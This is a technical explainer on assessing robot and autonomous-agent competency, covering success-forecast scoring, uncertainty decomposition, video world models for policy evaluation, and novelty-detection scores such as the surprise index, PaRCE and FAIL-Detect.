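The recurrent autoencoder had the best score in every row. Its lead was small on CartPole without noise, where there is little randomness to model, and much larger when noise of up to 20% of the action range disturbed the cart. The deterministic network can only forecast 0 or 1, so its Brier score equals its error rate. On noisy CartPole it was wrong 48.5% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

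In the last Pusher condition, the arm's strength varied between 50% and 100%, and the model was never given the value. The two networks with memory did much better than the one without, probably because a model with memory can keep the arm weak throughout a simulated run. A model without memory in effect picks a new strength at every step, so the weak and strong steps average out.

Scores can be compared within a row but are hard to compare across rows, because a Brier score depends on how predictable the outcomes are. If 95% of attempts succeed, a forecaster who always answers 95% scores about 0.05 without knowing anything about the particular attempt. The paper gives no overall success rates, so it isn't clear how much the 0.060 score with hidden arm strength reflects a good model and how much it reflects predictable outcomes.

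A low Brier score also doesn't guarantee that forecasts are *well-calibrated*, meaning that tasks given an 80% chance succeed about 80% of the time. Acharya and colleagues checked this separately for Pusher by plotting observed success rates against forecast ones. The recurrent autoencoder came closest to the ideal line but didn't match it exactly. The probabilistic network's forecasts clustered near 0 and 1. Such forecasts would mislead a dispatcher, because they would rarely show that a delivery's outcome was uncertain.

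### Separating chance from lack of knowledge

A forecast of 50% can mean that the task really is a toss-up, or that the models have too little data to tell. An ensemble of models offers a way to separate the two. Suppose M models forecast success with probabilities p₁ to p_M, and their average is p̄. The uncertainty of a single forecast, in bits, is its *entropy*:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

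Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when the odds are even. The total uncertainty of the ensemble is H(p̄), the entropy of the pooled forecast. If someone revealed which model was right, the uncertainty left would be that model's own entropy, which on average is (1/M) Σ H(pₘ). This remainder is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is what the revelation would remove:

epistemic = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ).

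To see that this measures disagreement, write the total as an average over the models, which is possible because p̄ is itself the average of the pₘ:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ [−pₘ log₂ p̄ − (1 − pₘ) log₂(1 − p̄)].

Subtracting the average entropy leaves

epistemic = (1/M) Σ [pₘ log₂(pₘ/p̄) + (1 − pₘ) log₂((1 − pₘ)/(1 − p̄))].

Each bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one model's forecast from the pooled forecast, so the epistemic part is zero only when all the models give the same forecast.

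Suppose two models forecast 0.9 and 0.1. The pooled forecast is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's entropy is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If both models had forecast 0.5, the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric.

Now suppose both models forecast a 0.9 chance of success. The total uncertainty is 0.47 bits, all of it aleatoric. The epistemic part would still be zero if the road had iced over and the true chance of success were 20%.

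*Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022), a short workshop paper, applies the same split to Pusher with an ensemble of recurrent autoencoders. Its entropies describe the predicted states, such as the arm's position and the ball's velocity, and its forecast is the chance of getting the ball to the target within 30 seconds.

| Condition | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Total (bits) | Forecast success |
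|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.129 | 0.376 | 0.505 | 99.6% |
| Noisy actions | 0.286 | 0.508 | 0.794 | 75.2% |
| States outside the training range | 0.153 | 0.690 | 0.843 | 84.3% |

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mostly worked as intended. Noise more than doubled aleatoric uncertainty. Starting outside the training range raised epistemic uncertainty from 0.376 to 0.690 bits and barely changed aleatoric uncertainty. But epistemic uncertainty also rose to 0.508 bits with noisy actions, even though the models had trained on them, presumably because noisy data is harder to learn from. A user who saw only the epistemic figure might have trouble telling a noisy environment from an unfamiliar one.

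The success forecast is harder to judge because the paper gives no observed success rate for any of the three conditions. Outside the training range, the forecast fell by 15 points to 84.3%, which could be about right or far too high. Pooling may account for some of the drop, since averaging models that disagree pulls a confident forecast towards the middle. The forecast was still higher than the one for noisy actions, a condition the training data included. (The total uncertainty in the same row is 0.843 bits, and the matching digits may be a coincidence or a copying error.) The high epistemic uncertainty, 0.690 bits, is a reason to distrust the forecast, but the paper gives no way to convert it into a corrected probability.

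### The residual model

In 2023, Acharya and colleagues tested the forecasts of their residual model, the autoencoder trained on what an ensemble leaves unexplained. They compared it with a plain recurrent autoencoder and a probabilistic network, using 250 scenarios in Pusher and 250 in which the simulated drone had to reach a location in time. For each environment, they trained one set of models on ample data and another on scarce data.

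| Environment and data | Residual autoencoder | Plain autoencoder | Probabilistic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, ample data | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Pusher, scarce data | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Drone, ample data | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, scarce data | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Against that baseline, the residual model was very good on Pusher, moderately useful on the drone with ample data, and barely better than the baseline on the drone with scarce data. The plain autoencoder did worse than the baseline in all four rows. The probabilistic network's drone scores are so high that its forecasts must often have been confident and wrong.

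The plain autoencoder's Pusher scores are puzzling, because the same kind of model averaged 0.088 on Pusher a year earlier. The averages aren't directly comparable, since the 2023 environment had noisy actions in every condition and the 2022 environment had them in only one condition in three. But that noisy 2022 condition scored 0.119, still far below the 0.391 from 2023. Chance doesn't explain the gap either. The later test used 250 scenarios rather than 1,000, but the standard error of a Brier score at that size can't exceed about 0.03.

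The set-ups also differed in other ways. The 2023 task had a time limit, and its scenarios varied the target and the starting positions of both arm and ball. The 2022 paper counted success within an episode, across 1,000 starting conditions that it doesn't describe in detail. The 2022 noise went up to 20% of the action range, but the 2023 paper doesn't report its noise level. Stronger noise or a tighter deadline could make the task harder, but the scenarios were clearly predictable, because the residual model scored 0.072 on the same ones. The later paper doesn't mention the discrepancy.

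The fivefold advantage on Pusher is therefore probably an overestimate, because the baseline had done much better before. Compared with the 2022 score for noisy actions, the improvement would be from 0.119 to 0.072. On the drone, it was from 0.272 to 0.190. The residual model is probably somewhat better, since its simulated trajectories were also the closest to the observed ones in both environments.

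### Forecasts from video world models

The models in these papers describe the world with 4 to 17 numbers. Since 2025, several groups have applied the same procedure to robots that work from camera images, using a video generator as the world model. They mainly aim to compare policies under development without running each one on a real robot. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluating OpenVLA, a robot policy that follows written instructions, took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 rollouts.

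In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) test a robot policy inside a video model. The policy receives a starting image and an instruction, and picks actions. The video model generates the frames that should follow, and the policy uses them to pick its next actions. At the end, GPT-4o judges from a sample of the frames whether the robot did what it was told. To check the method, Quevedo and colleagues ran OpenVLA both in the video model and in LIBERO, a conventional simulator whose results they treated as ground truth. They then added random noise to OpenVLA's actions to produce behaviour unlike anything in the video model's training data.

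| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| OpenVLA with noise 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| OpenVLA with noise 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA with noise 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The forecasts were too low for familiar behaviour and much too high for unfamiliar behaviour. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the video model is more likely to generate a false success when the actions are unlike its training data. Xu, Hu and colleagues found similar overestimates in world models trained on few failures. Misjudgements by GPT-4o are unlikely to be the main cause, because on LIBERO's own videos it missed only about 5% of successes and almost never labelled a failure as a success.

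Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the video model ranked the policies correctly. This holds within the unmodified results and within the noisy ones, but not when the two groups are combined. The unmodified policy averages 0.67 in LIBERO and 0.42 in the video model. With a little noise, it averages 0.09 in LIBERO and 0.50 in the video model. Someone choosing between them based on the forecasts would pick the noisy policy, which succeeds about a seventh as often in LIBERO. The 0.50 has a standard error of 0.15, so the reversal might be chance, but a usable forecast should have scored the noisy policy far lower than the unmodified one.

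In *WorldGym*, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues describe a later version of the system, which they used to forecast the success rates of policies trained for real robots. They report that the forecasts and real success rates "highly correlate" and that the model preserves the ranking of policies of different sizes and stages of training. A summary of *WorldGym* gives the correlation as 0.78. The system needs only one starting frame, so the team could edit that frame to test unfamiliar scenes. They found that current policies have trouble telling objects apart by shape. The video model still had difficulty showing objects being handled realistically, and in the earlier version an orange sometimes vanished during a task.

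*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports the most direct test on unfamiliar scenes. The team at Google DeepMind adapted Veo, a general video generator, to predict what four cameras would see as a two-armed robot moved, and compared its forecasts with more than 1,600 real trials. In ordinary scenes, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the system ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but its forecast success rates were lower than the real ones.

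For the unfamiliar scenes, the team edited the starting image to add a coloured cloth as a new background, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up. They then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For their best policy, the system correctly predicted that soft toys would reduce success the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. Forecast and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though across only a handful of conditions. Policies were harder to compare on new objects because all of them did badly.

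The team also measured how serious the ranking errors were, using the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[the forecasts put i and j in the wrong order].

Here Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, or of one policy in condition i, and the last factor is 1 if the order is wrong and 0 otherwise. If two policies have real success rates of 80% and 60% and the forecasts rank them in the wrong order, the score is 0.20. If the real rates are 80% and 79%, the same mistake gives a score of 0.01. For the four kinds of change to the scene, the score was 0.06.

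Veo's forecasts for unfamiliar scenes were too low, whereas Quevedo and colleagues' forecasts for noisy actions were too high. One explanation is that the soft toys were new to the robot's policy but probably familiar to Veo, which was trained on a huge collection of ordinary video. In the other test, the noisy actions were new to the world model itself. A forecast can remain useful when the situation is new only to the policy, but it is much less reliable when the situation is also new to the world model.

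Forecasts can correlate strongly with true success and rank policies correctly while still giving the wrong percentages. In the four rows for unmodified OpenVLA, the correlation is 0.98, yet the forecasts are between 16 and 31 points too low. They might be good enough for choosing the best of several policies, but a dispatcher deciding whether to send a robot or a van needs the actual probability, and would first have to correct the forecasts using real trials. A correction based on familiar behaviour would raise the forecasts, which would increase the error for noisy actions, where they are already too high.

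Individual simulated runs can be useful even when the predicted success rates are inaccurate. The Gemini team searched for dangerous behaviour by adding hazards to the starting image. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. The team repeated both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved as predicted.

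The simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge the videos. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Longer tasks give such errors more time to affect the outcome. Ma and colleagues compared seven video world models on eight kinds of task, using 324,000 simulated segments, with 20 to 30 segments in a complete run. Human annotators gave a run 2 points out of 3 if the video was poor but the outcome matched the real run, and only 1 if the video looked good but the outcome was wrong. The model's ability to keep following the robot's actions over a long run mattered most for a good forecast, while short-term visual realism mattered less.

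This makes it risky to judge a world model by how its videos look. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* reports that adding failures to the training data is only a partial remedy, because current designs still struggle to learn the effects of actions.

Reducing computation can also put policies in the wrong order. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes a test of three policies on 17 WorldGym tasks. With only two sampling steps, models whose latents were trained just to reconstruct images ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots. Models whose latents also accounted for change over time kept the correct order.

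In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) proposes that developers use world models as an inexpensive check before deployment and feed the results of occasional real trials back into the models. These trials need to include new policies as well as familiar ones. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation. A developer who keeps selecting the policy that scores best in the world model will tend to favour policies that exploit such flaws.

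## Scoring how unfamiliar the present situation is

Suppose a delivery robot's world model predicts that in two seconds the robot will be 4.0 metres along a path, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Two seconds later, the robot's sensors measure its position as 5.2 metres. Several methods can turn this mismatch into a novelty score, and an observation that is unusual under one method may not be unusual under another.

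### Likelihood and the surprise index

The most direct score is the *negative log-likelihood*, −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density that the model gives to the observation x. For a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

−log p(x) = ½((x − μ)/σ)² + log σ + ½ log 2π.

The robot's position scores 3.11, while a position of exactly 4.0 metres would score 0.23. A team can interpret these scores only by comparing them with scores from normal runs, because measuring in centimetres instead of metres would add about 4.6 to both, and adding sensors would also change the scale.

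The likelihood of an observation takes almost no time to calculate under a Gaussian. A variational autoencoder gives only a bound on the likelihood, and a flow model requires an integral that takes a lot of computation. The score also works only if unfamiliar observations get a low density, but Ward and colleagues note that generative models can give anomalous data a high density.

The *surprise index* uses a fixed scale from 0 to 1. It is the total probability of all the outcomes less probable than the one observed:

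SI(x) = ∫ p(y) dy, over all y with p(y) < p(x).

The robot is 2.4 standard deviations beyond its predicted position. Positions above 5.2 metres or below 2.8 metres are less probable than the observed one, and their total probability, which is the index, is about 0.016. A low index means a surprising observation, so a monitor whose scores should rise with surprise can use one minus the index. Conlon and colleagues compare the index to a p-value, and for a single Gaussian measurement it equals the two-sided p-value.

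With many variables, adding up the less probable outcomes one by one soon becomes impractical. Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, derived a formula for measurements that follow a joint Gaussian distribution:

ε = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)  and  SI = 1 − F(ε).

y is the list of measurements, μ is the list of their predicted means, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. F is the cumulative chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each measurement. For the delivery robot, ε is 2.4², or 5.76, and the formula again gives 0.016.

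Ratheesh and colleagues tested the index on a simulated spacecraft orbiting in the Sun–Earth system. They first kept the craft exactly on its planned path and varied its sensor noise, with 100 runs at each of five noise levels. When the noise matched the model, the index averaged 0.5, as expected, because every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely under a correct model. The index fell to zero when the noise variance was 1.5 or 2 times the assumed value, and rose to 1 when it was half or three-quarters of that value. An average near 1 is therefore also a warning, since real anomalies can go undetected when the model overestimates its uncertainty.

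A trained policy then steered the craft from starting points more scattered than those in its training. The average index stayed near 0.5 while the craft kept to its orbit, and it fell when the craft drifted away. The drift began earlier when the starting points were more scattered. The paper shows this with averages and two individual flights but gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

The formula requires inverting Σ, which covers every measurement so far. For 100 measurements of six numbers each, Σ has 600 rows and 600 columns. Because Σ grows with each measurement, the team checked only 100 points along each orbit. Pooling measurements can also hide a brief fault. Suppose 599 of the 600 numbers vary exactly as expected and one is five standard deviations from its expected value. On its own, that number would have an index of about 0.0000006, but the pooled index is about 0.24.

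Conlon and colleagues avoid the large matrix by calculating a separate index for each state variable at each step and taking the lowest. This keeps a single fault visible, but the lowest of many values is often small by chance. With ten independent variables and a correct model, at least one index falls below 0.05 about 40% of the time. Separate indices also miss unusual combinations. Wheel speeds of 1.4 metres per second on the left and 0.6 on the right may each be within the usual range, even if the two wheels normally turn at similar speeds.

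### Two normal outcomes

*Prediction error* is the squared distance between the forecast and the observation, ‖x − x̂‖². Ward and colleagues calculate it between the predicted latent and the one the encoder produces from the next image. It requires one forecast and a short wait for the outcome, but it scores every departure from a single predicted value as abnormal, even when several outcomes are normal.

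Suppose a robot always passes an obstacle about 1 metre to the left (−1) or right (+1), equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres on each route. A position of 0 means it has hit the obstacle. The average of the two routes is also 0, so a model that forecasts the mean predicts a collision every time. A single Gaussian fitted to both routes has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.0 metres.

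| Score | Normal pass at +1 m | Collision at 0 m |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error against the mean forecast | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative log-likelihood, single Gaussian | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| Surprise index, single Gaussian (low is surprising) | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Negative log-likelihood, model of both routes | −0.69 | 48.6 |
| Surprise index, model of both routes | 1.00 | practically 0 |

The first three scores rate the collision as more normal than a successful pass. The forecast causes this error, because the same likelihood and surprise formulas give the right answer once the model represents both routes. A generative model can represent both, but this helps only if the score uses the whole distribution. A monitor that drew a hundred simulated passes and measured the distance to their average would make the same error as the score in the first row.

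### Spread and disagreement

*Predictive spread* is the width of the forecast. Ward and colleagues' world model returns a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the next latent, and their score is the average of those standard deviations. A monitor can calculate it from a single pass through the network, before the next observation arrives.

For the same reason, the score doesn't reflect whether the forecast came true. The delivery robot's forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres whether the robot ends up at 4.1 metres or 5.2. Huang and colleagues make this objection to Ward and colleagues' score, which measures confidence in a forecast without comparing the forecast to what happened. A surprising observation can still affect the score indirectly one step later, because it becomes part of the history from which the model makes its next forecast. An unfamiliar history may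 well produce a wider forecast, but this depends on the network becoming more uncertain when its input is unfamiliar, and nobody trained it to do that.

Spread also rises where normal behaviour varies. At the obstacle with two routes, a single Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 1 metre on every pass, so the score would be high even when nothing was wrong.

*Ensemble disagreement* can avoid this, because it stays low when several models all predict the same two routes. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes how researchers have also rewarded an agent for visiting states where its models disagree, so that it collects the missing data.

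Disagreement is less reliable as a sign of unfamiliarity over a long simulated rollout. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied world models that learn latents from images, using four simulated control tasks and five training runs per task. It measured disagreement by training five extra networks to predict the next latent and comparing their predictions. When rollouts of an ordinary ensemble that predicts physical states began from the states with the highest disagreement, they became unstable and the uncertainty stayed high. Rollouts of the latent models instead drifted back towards familiar latents, so the disagreement shrank even though the simulated robot was still far from where the real one would have been.

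The familiar latents sometimes belonged to high-reward behaviour, which made the predicted outcome too optimistic. If a delivery robot's model drifted this way, its forecast might start on ice and end on ordinary pavement while all five networks agreed. Berger and colleagues caution that their pictures of this drift are qualitative. They also found that disagreement between networks is reliable for a single step, so an alarm that gets a new observation at every step is less affected than a forecast made before departure.

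A check that relies only on a learned model can show only that the model is consistent with itself. *When World Models Lie* (2026) therefore bases its safety filter on the gap between the latent state the model predicted and the one inferred from the next observation. This gap is a form of prediction error and can be measured only after the robot has taken the step.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses an observation and then rebuilds it. If it has trained only on normal observations, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The usual score is the mean squared difference between the original x and the rebuilt version x̂:

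reconstruction error = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

Computing the reconstruction error takes one pass through the autoencoder and needs no forecast. However, *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that some observations very far from the training data have zero reconstruction error.

Suppose a robot has driven only in straight lines, so its left and right wheels always turned at the same speed, between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second. The simplest autoencoder stores the average of the two speeds and reconstructs both speeds from it. If the robot skids, with one wheel at 1.4 and the other at 0.6, the reconstructed speeds are both 1.0 and the mean squared error is 0.16. If both wheels spin at 20 metres per second, the reconstructed speeds are both 20 and the error is zero, even though the robot has never driven that fast.

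The general proof for linear autoencoders follows the same lines. Let the columns of V be the directions that the autoencoder keeps, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. It rebuilds an observation a as aVVᵀ. Any observation of the form a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of numbers, then comes back unchanged, because VᵀV is the identity matrix:

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

Since c can be arbitrarily large, a can be arbitrarily far from the training data. Bouman and Heskes found similar behaviour in non-linear autoencoders, on small artificial datasets and on real images. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) reports that they also found that autoencoders can accurately reconstruct anomalies lying between groups of normal data. An autoencoder trained on passes to the left and right of an obstacle might therefore reconstruct the collision quite well.

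### PaRCE

A robot's vision system can also be more or less competent. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, use reconstruction error to estimate the probability that an image classifier has chosen the right label. A classifier's own probabilities assume that the image resembles its training data. Pohland and Tomlin therefore multiply the probability of its chosen label by an estimate of the probability that the image is familiar:

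competency = p̂ · Σ_c p_c [1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ_c)/σ_c − z)].

Here p_c is the classifier's probability for label c, p̂ is the highest of these probabilities, and ℓ is the image's reconstruction error. For each label, μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the error on familiar images held back from training. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. z sets how large the error must be for the image to count as unfamiliar. The team chooses z so that the average competency on the held-back images matches the classifier's accuracy.

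Suppose familiar images of every label have a mean error of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.002, and z is −1. An image with an error of 0.018 has a 50% chance of being familiar. If the error is 0.020, the chance is about 16%, and a classifier that is 95% sure of its label gets a competency of about 0.15.

Pohland and Tomlin tested PaRCE on three sets of images. The first classifier trained on scenes of an uninhabited moon, and the new images included astronauts and buildings. The second trained on German speed-limit signs of 30 km/h and above, and the new images showed 20 km/h signs. The third trained on the woods and lawns of a park, and the new images came from around its pavilion. The table gives the *AUROC*, which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a randomly chosen good one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score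 has an AUROC of 1. The columns compare PaRCE with the classifier's highest probability, an ensemble, and the distance to the nearest training examples.

| Task and images | PaRCE | Highest probability | Ensemble | Nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or unfamiliar, moon | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Correct or unfamiliar, signs | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Correct or unfamiliar, park | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
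| Correct or misclassified, moon | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Correct or misclassified, signs | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Correct or misclassified, park | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

PaRCE was excellent at recognising unfamiliar moon and park scenes. On the signs it did no better than the classifier's own probability, perhaps because a 20 km/h sign looks enough like a 30 km/h sign for the autoencoder to rebuild it easily. PaRCE was much weaker at spotting mistakes on familiar park images, where its score of 0.58 was barely better than guessing. Multiplying two probabilities should in principle cover both kinds of error, but the one based on reconstruction cannot help when the classifier mislabels an ordinary lawn.

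The team also altered familiar images by changing their brightness, contrast or colour saturation, adding noise, or pixelating them. PaRCE separated the changes that left accuracy high from those that severely reduced it with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87, the highest of the 12 methods on each of the three datasets. It took 0.02 to 0.09 seconds per image.

A second version shows which part of the image is unfamiliar. It hides one region at a time, has a network fill in the gap, and measures the error there. This worked very well on the moon images (0.98) but poorly on the park images (0.74), where another method reached 0.92. Pohland and Tomlin attribute the poor result to the algorithm that divides the image into regions, which often drew odd boundaries in the cluttered park scenes.

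### Carrying an observation back to noise

FAIL-Detect's main score, logpZO, uses a flow model that turns each observation into noise, Z. The noise from normal observations should follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so the score is ‖Z‖², the squared distance from zero. If the robot's normal position has a mean of 4.0 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, an exact flow maps a position of 5.2 metres to 2.4. This gives a score of 5.76, the same as ε in the surprise index.

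The full log-likelihood of an observation O would need an extra term:

log p(O) = log p(Z) + ∫₀¹ ∇·f ds.

The integral adds up how much the flow f stretches or squeezes space along a path. Xu and colleagues leave it out because it is hard to estimate when an observation has many dimensions. The score then takes much less computation, but sometimes the missing term matters. In the example of the obstacle with two routes, the flow is one-dimensional, so its paths can't cross and it has to carry the middle of the data to the middle of the noise. A normal pass at +1 metre ends at about 0.67 and scores 0.45, while the collision ends at exactly 0 and gets the lowest possible score. The flow has stretched an almost empty gap to fill the middle of the bell curve, and only the integral measures that stretching.

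There is a further difficulty with how FAIL-Detect calculates Z. The main text describes following the flow all the way, but the step-by-step instructions take one step:

Z = O + f(O, 0).

During training, the network learns to predict random noise minus an observation O. At the start of the path, its only information is the observation. If the noise is drawn independently of the observation, as is usual, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is −O, because the noise averages zero. A perfectly trained network would therefore return Z = 0 for every normal observation, rather than the bell-shaped scatter that Xu and colleagues describe.

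The score may still work, because real networks make errors that are probably larger on inputs unlike their training data. But it then measures the network's error more than the observation's probability, and it would miss an unfamiliar observation if the network happened to return −O for it.

Huang and colleagues also take a single step, but their method evaluates the network four times, including partway along the path. For a quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, an ideal network would map an observation of 1.2 to about 2.38 with this method, close to the exact value of 2.4.

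Published results under the name logpZO also need some care, because Ward and colleagues define it as the negative log-probability under a flow model, which differs from the formula in FAIL-Detect.

Xu and colleagues tested several other scores. *Random network distillation* trains one network on normal data to copy the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The score is the squared difference between the two outputs, which should be small only for inputs like those the first network was trained on. Another method groups the training observations into 64 clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. It needs no further training, but it works only if distances in the encoder's feature space reflect differences that matter.

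Two more scores use only the policy's planned actions. SPARC measures how smooth they are. STAC samples 256 plans at every step and checks whether they agree with the previous step's plans where the two overlap in time. Such scores work well for a policy whose actions become jerky or inconsistent when it runs into trouble, but they would miss one that smoothly and consistently does the wrong thing. STAC took 1.45 seconds per step on a workstation graphics card, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

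### Single frames and transitions

Some failures can't be detected from a single image. If a delivery robot's camera freezes on a view of an ordinary pavement, every frame looks normal. But an unchanging view is abnormal when the robot has been told to drive forward, though it would be fine if the robot had been told to wait.

PaRCE scores one image at a time. FAIL-Detect's logpZO receives the two most recent observations but not the actions, so it can't distinguish a robot that is stuck from one that is waiting. Huang and colleagues' score measures how well the latest latent fits the earlier ones and the commands sent in between. The commands also help with the problem of two normal routes, because only the left route is normal after a command to steer left.

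To score transitions, the world model needs action data and a record of the recent past. Transition scores can also miss unfamiliar things that don't change. If a green towel is already on the table, a world model may predict quite accurately that it will still be there in the next frame, even though no towel in the training data was green. A score for single frames would be more likely to catch the unfamiliar towel.

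### A bound in place of a threshold

Most scores need a threshold, and choosing one by hand usually involves some idea of what the anomalies will look like. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) avoids choosing a threshold by hand by comparing several predictions from the same world model. The aim is to detect lasting changes in how a game or simulated robot works, such as cars becoming invisible or a door no longer opening.

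Their main tests use a world model called DreamerV2, which summarises the past, including actions, as a history h. It can predict the present latent z from the history alone, or from the history and the current image x together. The team also gives it an empty history, h₀. Writing KL(p ‖ q) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two predictions, the situation counts as normal as long as

KL(p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)) ≤ KL(p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)) − KL(p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)).

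The left side measures how much the new image changes a prediction made from history, and it is small when events go as expected. The right side measures how much closer the image alone brings an uninformed prediction to the fully informed one. Suppose the three divergences, from left to right, are normally 1, 12 and 4. The left side is 1 and the right side is 12 − 4 = 8, so there is no alarm. If a door then fails to open, the divergences might become 9, 12 and 6, and the alarm sounds because 9 is greater than 12 − 6 = 6. If the image makes the uninformed prediction worse, the right side is negative, and the alarm always sounds because the left side is a divergence and can't be negative.

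The evaluation used agents trained in ordinary versions of Atari games, simulated robot tasks and a small grid world, with 300 episodes run in each altered version. The bound was compared with two methods with tuned thresholds, RIQN and PP-Mare. RIQN is an ensemble of five models, and PP-Mare measures the average pixel difference between the image predicted from history and the image rebuilt after seeing the real one. The bound's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unaltered environment, while RIQN's averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the robot tasks.

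The table shows the average delay, in time steps, between the first visible sign of a change and the alarm. The last column gives the AUROC when the left side of the bound is used as an ordinary score.

| Change | Delay, bound | Delay, PP-Mare | Delay, RIQN | AUROC, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars invisible | at most 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.87 | at least 0.99 |
| Kangaroo: floors swapped | 9.9 | 85.2 | 166.3 | 0.79 |
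| Boxing: one arm only | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 | 0.71 |
| Walking robot: slight noise | 17.6 | 50.9 | 2.73 | 0.57 |
| Four-legged robot: less damping | 89.8 | 49.1 | 94.3 | 0.51 |

The bound was very good at detecting obvious changes but not subtle ones. When the four-legged robot's joints had less damping, the bound's AUROC was close to chance, and the other two methods did slightly worse than chance. The models in these tests worked from images, and damping changes how a robot moves but not how it looks in any one frame. RIQN detected slight noise much sooner, although its high false-alarm rate makes this less impressive.

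The calculation was about 500 times faster than RIQN on Atari and 1,300 times faster on the robot tasks. It worked less well with a transformer-based world model, taking an average of 13.4 steps to detect that the cars in Freeway had frozen, compared with at most 0.01 with DreamerV2. It can't be used with diffusion models that generate images directly, because they have no latent predictions to compare.

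Without a threshold to adjust, a team cannot accept more false alarms in return for catching subtler changes, because training fixes both sides of the inequality. The supporting theory also assumes a perfectly trained model.

The bound still depends on what the agent saw in training. In one test, the grid-world agent had always walked from left to right through a door, so it had rarely seen the door from the other side. The team disabled the goal and counted only contact with the fake goal as novel. The alarm was 49% accurate because it often went off at other moments, most commonly at the unfamiliar view through the open door. When they trained an agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 91%.

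## Why a likelihood can rate unfamiliar inputs as normal

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed estimating the probability density of a neural network's training data and not trusting the network on inputs where that density is low. For a long time, no model could estimate the density of images well enough to use this safeguard. By 2018 several models seemed able to, and *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the safeguard worked.

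"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports a test of Glow, a normalising flow, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The test compared the likelihoods Glow assigned to CIFAR-10 photographs held back from training with those it assigned to images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. The results are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was higher by an average of about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore tend to flag the familiar animals and vehicles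 before the unfamiliar house numbers.

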